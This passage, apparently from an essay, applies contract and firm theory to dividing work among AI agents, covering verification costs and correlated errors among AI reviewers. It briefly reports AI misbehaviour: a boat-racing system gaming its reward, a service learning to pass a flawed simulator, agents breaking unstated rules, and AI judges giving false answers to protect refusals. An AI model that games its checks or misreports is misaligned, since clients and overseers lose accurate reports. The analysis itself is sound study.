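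Some evidence suggests that trust shortens real contracts. In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, Crocker and Reynolds (1993) studied how the US Air Force bought aircraft engines. They argued that a fuller contract restrains opportunism but takes more resources to design, and concluded that the parties chose the amount of detail that kept total cost down.

Reynolds (1989) had tested a similar idea in *Relational Contract*, a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised. Reynolds used 44 observations from 13 engine contracts with two suppliers, and measured how firmly each contract fixed the price at the start. Contracts fixed the price more firmly when the supplier had a worse reputation, which Reynolds judged from its litigation record, and less firmly when delivery was further off or the technology was less certain.

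The clause calculation predicts the reputation result, because a supplier that exploits gaps makes each gap more expensive. The result about uncertainty also makes sense, even though a more likely contingency should make a clause more valuable. When nobody knows what the right action will be, a good clause is harder to draft, and a bad one can commit both sides to the wrong action. The evidence is thin, because two suppliers may differ in many ways besides reputation, and the type of price is a weak indicator of how fully the Air Force described the engine.

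### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield and Koh's comparison of a reward to an incomplete contract goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). A reward function gives the system a score for each action in each situation, much as a complete contract would state what the client pays for each. Designers can't write a perfect reward function for most of the same reasons firms can't write complete contracts. They don't think of every situation, each addition takes effort, and they don't know how to train for some of what they care about. They may also prefer to release a system and revise the reward when they know more.

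OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a slip.

They also warn that adding a precise term can make matters worse, an argument they take from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Likewise, a designer who strongly rewards a self-driving car for speed may get a car that cooperates less with other drivers. The clause calculation above omits this effect because it assumes that a clause about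 one thing doesn't affect the rest of the job.

People can work under incomplete contracts because they share a great deal that isn't written in them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes walks around it, because she can infer that law and custom add a term to her contract that forbids breaking things.

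A simple rule, such as disturbing as little as possible, could not replace the worker's judgment. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. The worker knows which case she is in because she can predict what the people around her would condemn.

She also has reasons to care, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. An AI service without self-interest has no wages or career to protect, so it lacks the foundry's motive to exploit a gap, but it also lacks some of a worker's ordinary motives to fill one well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that predict which actions a community would judge wrong and count that judgement against them.

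They were writing before today's language models, which have learned a lot about human customs from text and would probably recognise that the vase matters. But a model can't learn from public text how a particular firm works, for instance which alloy the pump firm stopped using after an accident. Hadfield and Koh treat gap-filling as a design choice, so developers have to decide when an agent should use its own judgement and when it should ask a person.

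### How language models handle gaps

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and writing a report from access logs. One version gives full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules are either vague or missing. In one task, the full instructions are to count the lines in a file. When the goal is vague, the instructions are to produce a suitable summary, and when it is missing, they name the file but not what to produce.

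The researchers ran five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and information. They ran each combination three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and followed all the original rules, including any it hadn't seen. Agents could ask questions but received no answers. The last column estimates the success rate if runs in which the agent asked a question had succeeded as often as the same system's runs with full instructions.

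| Instructions | Finished the task (%) | Kept to the rules (%) | Did both (%) | Did both, if questions were answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Vague context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Vague rules | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
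| Missing rules | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The zero is a harsh score, because the researchers gave the agents tools that broke the unstated rules, and a human contractor might have used some of them too. An agent without a goal often failed to finish, so its client would at least know that something was wrong. An agent without the rules finished as often as one with full instructions, but it broke a rule every time it finished. It seldom asked questions, presumably because nothing in the task looked incomplete.

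Even with the best of the six incomplete versions, the success rate was only 44 per cent of the rate with full instructions. If the pump firm's supplier guessed that badly, the firm should write the clause, because the clause is worthwhile whenever that figure is below 60 per cent. But the researchers deliberately removed things that mattered, and most of what an ordinary order leaves out is easier to guess.

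A client also can't judge how well a model guesses from how well it follows full instructions. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, did best with full instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the incomplete versions. A model's guesses can also vary between attempts at the same task. DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but all three times on 11.0 per cent.

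Farrag (2026) writes in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* that a gap in a software specification can reappear in a different form each time a model regenerates the code. Farrag uses Williamson's theory to argue that a written specification governs a code generator as a contract governs a supplier. The comparison applies better to the cost of gaps than to opportunism, because the specification mainly has to inform the generator. The argument draws on a review of 67 sources, but nobody independently checked how Farrag selected them.

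### What asking is worth

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and tested five models on the resulting 285 incomplete tasks. Another language model played a user who knew the missing information and supplied it when an agent asked for it.

In the benchmark that tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 of the incomplete versions without asking questions, and 78 when it could ask. Selection explains part of the drop from 100 to 47, because the researchers had picked tasks that their reference models could solve, and half of the incomplete versions were ones that agents had consistently failed in earlier trials. The rise from 47 to 78 is more informative, because it shows that answers helped a great deal but still left a gap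 of 22 tasks.

The five models also solved 75 to 92 per cent of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, such as which team should receive a report, but 31 to 37 per cent of those that lacked a constraint, such as a budget or a cut-off date. This is consistent with models guessing well about common practice and badly about a particular client's wishes, though only 12 of the tasks lacked background knowledge.

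A vague phrase could also do more damage than leaving the detail out. Pu and colleagues observed that agents often made confident wrong assumptions about a phrase like "the file", but sometimes asked when the detail was missing entirely. Similarly, in the *AM-Bench* estimates, a missing goal was worse than a vague one when nobody answered questions, but better once the researchers allowed for answers.

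Some models asked far more questions than others for almost the same benefit. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt as Opus 4.5, but gained 32 percentage points to Opus's 31. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that its user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When it was told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and the score rose by 16.7. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, and whether that gain justifies them depends on the value of the user's time.

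Training can teach an agent to ask more selectively. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked first on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was necessary for about 84 per cent of all instructions, vague or clear. That may not be good enough for the pump firm, because the change in the safety rule affects only one order in twenty. If the agent misjudged about 16 per cent of clear orders, its needless questions would cost about 1.5 per order, more than the 1 that the firm loses to wrong guesses. An agent that asks selectively is more likely to be worthwhile where gaps are common or mistakes are expensive.

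Agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but some evidence suggests that they don't adjust much. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, varying how clearly the instruction identified its target and how far the damage could spread. Unclear targets were the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs that an error would spread widely had only a weak effect.

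### When one agent saves a specification

If three services design the valve, each needs an instruction. The client's order goes to the drawing service, which instructs the calculating service, which instructs the checking service. Suppose each instruction has ten gaps like the one about the alloy, and each service guesses correctly four times in five. The expected loss is 10 per instruction and 30 for the whole job. If one agent does all three tasks, it needs only the client's order, so the expected loss is 10.

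This overstates the saving for routine work, because a firm can write an instruction once and use it many times. If the calculating service will handle 1,000 valves, a clause that costs 2 is worth writing even though the service is honest, because it prevents an expected loss of 1 on each valve. Ten such clauses cost 20, or 0.02 per valve. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) studies a similar choice, between writing one contract that provides for different circumstances and writing a new, simpler contract each time. A single agent saves most on specification when the job is unusual and nobody has written standing instructions for its parts.

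The drawing service can also attach the client's order to its own instruction, which takes almost no effort and supplies any missing details that the order contains. But the order doesn't cover decisions that the drawing service made along the way, such as thickening the neck of the valve because of an old failure, and the calculating service needs to know about those.

Bundling also doesn't help when the client forgets to specify something. In *AM-Bench*, the agent that received the request also did the work, yet success fell from 76.5 per cent to between 0 and 34 per cent when the request was incomplete. If the pump firm doesn't say that the valve will carry drinking water, a single agent may choose the wrong alloy, just as three services may. If the single agent notices the gap, though, it can ask the firm once and use the answer in all three jobs. With three services, the firm may have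 to answer the same question three times, or the service that notices may not be the one that chooses the alloy.

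## The cost of checking the work

A service that interprets its order correctly can still get the work wrong, so the pump firm has to decide how much to check. Verification cost is the cost of checking the work plus the loss from errors that go undetected. More checking costs more but reduces that loss.

Suppose each drawing has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong one costs the firm 100, and a check catches nine errors in ten. Checking a drawing then prevents an expected loss of 2% × 90% × 100 = 1.8. The firm should check every drawing if a check costs 1. If a check costs 3, the firm should check only a few, to make sure that the error rate hasn't risen.

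This calculation assumes that nobody is dishonest. Dishonesty changes how much the firm can learn from a check.

### Honest and strategic errors

An honest error is one the service hasn't tried to hide, usually because it doesn't know about it, while a strategic error is one it has placed or disguised so that the client won't find it.

Suppose the service delivers 1,000 drawings, 2 per cent of them wrong, and the firm checks 100 at random with a test that catches every error. The chance that all 100 are right is roughly 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, so the firm finds at least one error about 87 per cent of the time. If it finds two, it can guess that about 18 remain among the other 900, although a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

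If the service knows which 100 drawings the firm will check, it can take care over those and put all its faults in the others. The firm would then find nothing wrong, and 20 bad drawings would go to the foundry. Choosing the sample after the drawings arrive prevents this and costs almost nothing.

Random sampling doesn't help if the service can choose faults that the test won't reveal. In *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, Barzel (1982) gave the example of a buyer who tests a rope by trying a short piece at one end. If the maker might have strengthened only that end, the buyer has to test the whole rope, while an honest maker's rope is probably about as strong in the middle as at the end.

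An honest service can also flag the work it is unsure about. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 drawings, and these include 14 of the 20 wrong ones. If the firm checks those 100, it finds 14 errors, compared with an average of two if it checked 100 at random. The other six errors still cost the firm 600. Removing opportunism therefore makes checking cheaper, but the firm still needs to check.

A test can miss errors that nobody deliberately hid. In another of Barzel's examples, shoppers judge how apples taste by their colour, and growers use a fertiliser that makes apples redder without improving the taste. Barzel points out that a grower need not realise this is wasteful, because he is only responding to the prices shoppers pay. Training can have a similar effect on an AI service, as when a valve-design service learns to produce designs that pass in a flawed simulator. If the pump firm uses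 the same test as the developer, it will underestimate the error rate even with a perfectly random sample. It needs a different test, such as casting a few valves and raising the pressure until they burst.

### Measurement as a reason for firms

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms arise when people produce something together and nobody can easily tell who did how much. Their example was two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Suppose an hour of hard lifting by one man adds $10 to their joint takings, which they split equally. He gets only $5 of that, so if taking it easy for the hour is worth $6 to him, he slacks, and their takings are $10 lower. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that the men would do better with someone to watch them, and that this person should keep whatever is left after paying them, so that he has a reason to watch carefully.

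Barzel imagined a production line made up of one-worker firms, each of which buys the half-finished product from the one before. Some industries in Birmingham worked like this in the 1860s. Nobody shirks, because each worker earns only what his own product fetches. But a half-finished product may be hard to judge, so the next worker may find it cheaper to watch what goes into it, much as airlines send engineers to inspect their aircraft while Boeing builds them.

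According to Barzel, one step of this kind gives no clear reason to form a firm. With two such steps in a row, the third worker has to watch both the first and the second. The second could report what he saw of the first, but he gains by exaggerating, so the third has to look for himself. With *n* such steps in a row, the workers make 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 inspections in total, while a single supervisor would make *n*. For five steps, that is 15 inspections instead of 5. Barzel suggested that firms exist to save this duplication.

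The saving depends on the second worker's temptation to exaggerate. If he reports honestly, the third can rely on his report, and the five separate firms need only five inspections. The report might be mistaken, but so might a supervisor's. Similarly, honest men don't need anyone to measure how hard each one lifts, though somebody may still want to know which of them dropped a crate, to prevent it from happening again. Both theories therefore give good reasons to inspect work when everyone is honest, but they need shirking or exaggeration to explain why the inspector should own the business.

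There is some evidence that companies bring human work in-house when it is hard to measure. In *Integration of the Sales Force*, Anderson and Schmittlein (1984) studied companies that sold electronic components and could either employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives. The companies were more likely to use employees where the work needed more specific investment, where performance was harder to evaluate, and where both were true. Contrary to two other predictions of the theory, they were not more likely to use employees where transactions were more frequent, or where specific investment coincided with an uncertain environment.

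*The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985) covered 159 US sales districts of 13 component manufacturers. Its main finding was that the harder a salesperson was to evaluate, the more likely the company was to employ the salesperson directly, replacing commission with surveillance. Employees were also more common in districts that needed a lot of work other than selling, which a commission on sales doesn't reward.

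These results support the measurement theory for people. They are weaker evidence about AI services, because commission and surveillance are both ways to make someone work who might prefer not to. Employees were also more common where products were complex and hard to learn. This could happen even with honest salespeople, since a company may find it easier to teach its own staff. But the people studied could both slack and make mistakes, so the results can't separate the effects of slacking from those of mistakes.

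### Work that is easy or hard to check

An honest service saves its client the most when checking takes much less effort than doing the work. Suppose the pump firm wants a schedule that puts sixty orders through three furnaces and meets every deadline. Making one may take a planner all day, but anyone can check it in a few minutes by reading the list of dates.

Suppose the firm also wants a summary of 300 old reports on valve failures. To find out whether the summary omits anything important, somebody has to read the reports, which is most of the work of writing it. If an engineer would charge 10 to write the summary, and the service charges 1 but a full check costs another 10, the engineer is cheaper. The firm could instead check a random 30 of the reports. This would probably reveal a careless summary, but if the summary omits one crucial failure that appears in a single report, the sample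 has a one in ten chance of including that report.

Barzel predicted that separate firms would trade with each other where output is easy to measure, and that a single firm would carry out the steps in between. He noticed that grocers bought the cookies they sold but only rented shelf space to bakeries for bread, which doesn't keep as well, though he admitted that the comparison was casual. A designer can also use the prediction to divide a job among AI services, even if all of them are honest. The best place to divide it is where the result is easy to check, because the firm can then catch an error before the next service builds on it. If nobody can check the drawing until the calculation is finished, separating the two gives the firm no extra chance to catch a mistake.

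Hydari and Muzaffar use a broader idea of verification cost, which includes finding out whether an output is complete and whether the client could defend it to others. They expect companies to buy a capability as an outside component if its verification cost is low and responsibility for its output is easy to transfer, and otherwise to keep control of the evidence, the review and the signature. An auditor might buy software that extracts figures from documents but keep the final approval of the accounts. The auditor would have reason to do this even if the software were honest, because regulators and clients want a person to be responsible for honest mistakes too. But this reasoning only covers who controls the approval, and one agent or twenty could do the work that leads up to it.

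Checking can also take up the time that AI saves. Farrag cites data on more than 10,000 software developers in which the number of accepted code changes rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent, but the organisations delivered no faster. The data don't prove that review was the cause, since other steps may also have held up delivery. But a company that produces drafts faster gains little if its reviewers are already busy.

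### Errors that models share

A second AI service can check the first, but it will catch fewer errors if the two share weaknesses. Suppose the first service gets 10 per cent of its drawings wrong and the reviewer normally misses 10 per cent of errors. If the reviewer is no more likely to miss the first service's errors than any others, 1 per cent of the drawings are wrong and get through. If the two share weaknesses and the reviewer misses 60 per cent of the first service's errors, 6 per cent of the drawings are wrong and get through.

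Reviewers also reject some good work. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drawings, of which 100 are bad, and catches 90 of the bad ones. If it also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest, it rejects 90 good drawings. Half of its warnings are then false, and someone has to work out which.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. One dataset held 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common,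 and so did more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

That 60 per cent is how often the models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, not the share of errors that a reviewer would miss. A reviewer that answers a question itself and compares answers misses an error only if it chooses the same wrong option as the first model. If it gets half of the first model's failed questions wrong, and agrees with the first model on 60 per cent of those, it misses 30 per cent of the errors. If the two agreed on those questions only by chance, it would miss about 17 per cent.

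Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating the judge's own answers as the correct ones. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions that it gets wrong itself. If the pump firm saves money by using a weak model to review a strong one, it should expect many false warnings.

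More recent studies have measured whole panels of judges. They convert a panel into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so the nine are worth about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on ten judges, all models whose weights are public. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product labels for online shops.

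| Study | Judges in the panel | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

Adding more judges of the same sort hardly helps. At the correlation of 0.36 in *SynthAVE*, even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, independent judges.

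The nine judges were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the researchers would have expected all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. Even if the pump firm accepted only unanimous verdicts from such a panel, up to 51 of every 341 could be wrong.

Choosing judges from different families of related models helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors remained after changes of family, instructions or training seed (the random starting point). Some of the measured correlation may also come from the answer keys. If a key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, several good judges will appear to make the same mistake.

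A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The panel in *SynthAVE*, by contrast, did better than any of its members, so whether voting helps depends on the task and the models.

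At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions. This would be very useful to someone who could recognise the right answer. The pump firm could ask 15 services for a furnace schedule and keep any schedule that meets the deadlines. This doesn't work for a legal question, because a client who could reliably pick out the right answer would have little need to ask.

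### Should one agent check its own work?

An agent that checks its own drawing doesn't have to explain it to anyone. If it thickened the neck of a valve because of an old failure, it won't report the thick neck as a mistake. But if it misread "standard finish" when it drew the valve, it will probably misread it again when it checks. The error correlation of 0.53 within a model family suggests that the correlation would be even higher when an agent checks its own work, though this is an inference.

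Suppose the agent gets 10 per cent of drawings wrong. Checking its own work costs 0.5 per drawing and misses 60 per cent of the errors. A reviewer from another model family costs 2 per drawing, including the handover, and misses 30 per cent. The table gives the expected cost per drawing, ignoring repairs and false warnings.

| | A wrong drawing costs 100 | A wrong drawing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
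| Nobody checks | 10 | 2 |
| The agent checks its own work | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| A separate reviewer checks | 5 | 2.6 |

The separate reviewer costs 1.5 more and prevents a further 3 per cent of drawings from going wrong, so it is worth having when a wrong drawing costs more than 50. Below that, bundling the drawing and the checking is better. If an ordinary program can do the check, for instance by comparing the valve's dimensions with those of the pump, the agent can run the program and the firm loses little by bundling. A separate reviewer is most useful where checking takes judgement.

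The reviewer doesn't have to belong to another company. Buying the drawing and the check from different companies may not provide an independent view, because both companies may use the same model. A reviewer that sees only the drawing service's description of the job will repeat any misreading of the order, so the firm should also give it the original order.

A separate reviewer is more valuable if an agent can conceal faults, since an agent that hid a fault while drawing has no reason to reveal it when checking its own work. But the reviewer has to be willing to report what it finds, and some judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiments gave false answers to protect refusals they approved of.

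Dividing the work also leaves results that people can inspect. The drawing service has to send its drawing to the calculating service, which can use only what it receives. If a valve bursts, the firm can read the messages and find that the calculation assumed bronze while the drawing specified steel. A careful client would also ask a single agent to write down its intermediate results. But the agent might have worked from something else, even without meaning to mislead anyone, and the firm would then look for the fault in the wrong place.

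## The cost of passing information between services

Communication cost is the cost of moving information between services, plus the loss from information that doesn't get across. For example, if the drawing service thickens the neck of a valve because of an old failure, the calculating service won't know why unless the drawing service passes the reason on. Even honest services incur this cost, because each one sees only part of the job.

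### Teams that share a goal

Team theory is the closest economists have come to a formal model of services without self-interest. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) studies how best to provide information and divide it among decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs. Nobody in such a team gains by lying, so the remaining problems are deciding who should find out what, who should tell whom, and what members should do with what they know.

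Suppose one service draws the valve and another picks the alloy. Four orders in five are for normal pressure, which calls for a thin neck and bronze. The rest are for high pressure, which calls for a thick neck and steel. Only the drawing service sees the pressure. If the neck doesn't suit the alloy, the valve is useless and the firm loses 100. A thin bronze valve at high pressure wears out early and costs the firm 40, while a thick steel valve at normal pressure wastes metal worth 15.

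If the two services can't communicate, the alloy service should always pick bronze and the drawing service should always draw a thin neck. The expected loss is 20% × 40 = 8, compared with 80% × 15 = 12 if they always make steel valves with thick necks. Knowing that the pressure is high doesn't help the drawing service unless the alloy service knows it too, because drawing a thick neck on a bronze valve would raise the loss from 40 to 100.

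A message about the pressure would remove the loss of 8, so the drawing service should send one with every order if a message costs less than 8. It could also send a message only when the pressure is high, and the alloy service could take silence to mean normal pressure. That costs a fifth as much on average, so it is worthwhile if a message costs less than 40. But both services have to know the convention, and if a message were lost, the drawing service would draw a thick neck, the alloy service would pick bronze, and the firm would lose 100.

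A promise to disclose everything relevant, like Williamson's general clause, only partly solves the problem, because a service may not know what is relevant to another. If the drawing service doesn't know that pressure affects the choice of alloy, it can either leave the pressure out or send everything it has, which the other service then has to read.

Team theorists have compared patterns of communication. Arrow and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979) models a team in which one manager divides resources among many production processes, each run by a local manager. In one of its two patterns, the resource manager has full information and each local manager knows only about his own process. A coordinating agent that receives reports from several specialised agents is in a position similar to the resource manager's. Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team*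 (1972) compares messages about prices with messages about demand when the team must decide before it has finished exchanging messages.

The assumption of shared beliefs is strong. It excludes the honest disagreements that Langlois thought might lead firms to merge. Two services built on different models could disagree in the same way even if both had only the client's goals.

### Where specialisation stops

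Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. Becker and Murphy (1992) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists usually sets the limit before market size does. In their model, a team of *n* workers shares out the tasks of making one product. A worker with fewer tasks can learn each of them better, so output per worker, *B*, rises with *n*, but so does the cost of coordination per worker, *C*. The team should add specialists until one more would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

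Suppose *B* = 10√*n*, and each worker spends 1 on keeping in step with each colleague, so that *C* = *n* − 1.

| Workers in the team | Output per worker | Coordination cost per worker | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The best size is 25. If coordination cost half as much, the best size would be 100.

Becker and Murphy use doctors as an example. A paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several such doctors. Most paediatricians therefore treat all the common illnesses. Specialists are more common for liver disease and cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

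Becker and Murphy's coordination cost, *C*, includes shirking and hold-up as well as honest failures to communicate. If AI services don't shirk or hold anyone up, *C* is lower but still above zero, so the optimal team in the model has more specialists. This is compatible with Williamson's view that opportunism is the reason to integrate, though that view might lead one to expect the reverse. Becker and Murphy don't ask who should own the work, and they count people as one team whether they work for the same firm or for different ones.

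They also give two examples of groups with less conflict. Members of traditional families care about one another, which made it easier to divide their work extensively. Honeybees divide their work too, but they do so less in smaller colonies, and the extent also depends on how hard it is to communicate where food is. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, though the bees suggest that communication can limit specialisation even where shirking is a minor problem.

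The gain from specialising may also be smaller for AI. In the economic model, it comes from the time each worker spends learning. A developer trains an AI model once and copies it, so one agent can know chemistry, finance and law without giving up anything to learn them. That favours fewer, more general agents, but we would need figures for both effects to tell whether it outweighs the fall in *C*. An agent still has a limited context window, and it costs more to run when that window is full of material the task doesn't need.

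*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models the cost of communication as the time people take to absorb what others send. People can absorb one kind of information faster by specialising in it, and they should work together when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. The best networks in the model are centralised, and people delegate to subordinates only when overloaded. An earlier version (1992) treats the design of a firm as a choice of who may communicate with whom, since closing some channels saves everyone's time.

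The number of channels between services grows quickly as services are added. Twenty services have 190 pairs, but a coordinator can reach all of them through 20 links. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give this as one advantage of central control. They expect AI to make central control more advantageous by turning local knowledge, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what his customers like, into data that can be transmitted, and by giving the centre the capacity to use it. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

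Part of their argument depends on self-interest, because it uses a theory of ownership in the tradition of Grossman and Hart, in which managers invest more when they expect a larger share of the gains. A service that takes no share does not need this incentive. The saving in links and the greater capacity at the centre do not depend on self-interest, and they support having one coordinating agent whoever owns the others. Bolton and Dewatripont's result suggests that this agent should do the work itself until it has more than it can handle.

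### Boundaries where little has to cross

These models can be used to work out how many specialists to have, but not where to divide the job. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, proposes dividing it where the fewest and simplest things must pass from one side to the other. She distinguishes the costs of opportunism from what she calls mundane transaction costs, which are the costs of defining what changes hands, counting or measuring it, and paying for it.

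In Baldwin's example, a medieval smithy and a kitchen have five workers each. Within each workplace, everyone hands material, energy or information to everyone else, but the only thing that passes between the two is a finished iron pot hook. The blacksmith and the cook both know what a pot hook is, so they can easily agree on one and pay for it. If a boundary separated two of the smithy's workers from the other three, twelve one-way channels would cross it instead of one. Baldwin calls the handover of the pot hook a thin crossing point, unlike the many thick ones inside the smithy.

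She argues that the pot hook would still be the best place for the boundary even if the cooks knew everything about iron and the smiths could cook, because the two groups would still have different interests and different information at each moment. Two copies of one AI model are in a similar position even if neither has any interests, because the copy that drew the valve has read the old accident report and the copy that does the calculation hasn't.

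A company that makes laptops and one that makes disk drives have a thick crossing point between them, because each one's designers keep needing answers from the other's. If the laptop company pays only for finished drives, the drive maker will skimp on answering questions. If it pays for every answer, it will get more answers than it needs. Honest services would give useful answers and no others, so the companies could pay only for the drives. Honesty therefore saves some of the mundane costs too, because people do much of the defining and counting to protect themselves. The services would still spend time asking, answering and reading.

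A designer can also make a thick crossing point thinner. In 1994 a car company needed a new plastic for its interiors. It wrote eight requirements, including strength, cost and resistance to heat, and attached a test to each, so that the plastic company could work largely on its own. But the car company also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which it could neither define nor test, so the two companies had to send samples back and forth until one worked. The pump firm could likewise fix the wall thickness and the permitted alloys before any service starts, but only if it already knows which decisions affect one another.

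Langlois (2005), in *The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs*, explains when such rules are worth their cost. Before the railways, merchants in the American Midwest traded wheat in sacks, each from a known farmer, and paid for the sacks and for the men who carried them. Railways and grain elevators made it much cheaper to ship wheat in bulk, but bulk shipping mixed different farmers' wheat together. The exchange in Chicago therefore created standard grades and appointed inspectors. The grades were expensive to set up, but the exchange paid for them once and saved on every later shipment. A shared format for valve drawings similarly pays off over thousands of valves but not over one.

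Langlois also explains why an office hires a secretary instead of buying typing, filing and telephone answering separately. The tasks are standard, but nobody knows which will come next, and arranging each one through a market would cause delays. This argument for bundling is weaker for software, because a program can call a typing service instantly and count the calls. Langlois notes that cash machines and websites already count and charge for individual choices.

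His other example favours bundling more strongly. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten men divided the work and made about 48,000 pins a day. By Karl Marx's time, one machine did many of the same tasks and made 145,000. The machine combined several tasks instead of dividing the labour more finely, so half-finished pins no longer passed from one person to another. A general AI model that draws, calculates and checks also combines tasks. However, Langlois expected machines to absorb tasks that had become routine, and a general model takes on irregular ones too.

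Langlois claims that mundane costs are at least as important as specific investments in explaining what firms do for themselves, and quite probably far more important. He supports this with history rather than measurements, so it is a plausible reading of some well-known cases. It also depends on what counts as mundane, because he includes the salaries of supervisors and police, who would have much less to do among honest people.

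Extensive communication doesn't always require a common owner. Baldwin uses the term "transaction-free zone" for a place where people pass things around without counting them. Companies are the usual kind, but open-source software projects are another. These projects need no boundary because anyone can use the code without using it up, which leaves little room for opportunism. Honest services could also form such a zone if the companies that own them allowed it.

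### A calculation in tokens

For a language model, the cost of absorbing information is partly a bill. An agent usually works in steps, and the software that runs it sends the model the whole record of the job again at each step. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, which comes to

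1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5.05 million tokens.

If four agents each do 25 steps and reread only their own records, each agent reads 1,000 × (25 × 26) / 2 = 325,000 tokens, and the four together read 1.3 million. Dividing the work saves 3.75 million tokens, not counting the tokens they use to communicate.

They also need a briefing covering the order, the standards and the decisions they share. If it is *b* tokens long and every agent rereads it at every step, it adds 100*b* tokens. Four agents use fewer tokens than one as long as 1.3 million + 100*b* is less than 5.05 million, so *b* has to be under 37,500. That limit is more than a third of everything the single agent would have accumulated by the end of the job.

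With *n* steps that each add *t* tokens, *k* agents are cheaper than one if

*b* < ½*tn*(1 − 1/*k*).

The limit on the briefing's length is 25,000 tokens with two agents and 45,000 with ten. If the length is fixed, adding agents always lowers the cost, because the briefing is included in 100 steps however many agents share them. This is misleading because the briefing would have to grow as agents are added, since each agent would do less of the job itself and have to learn more of it from the briefing.

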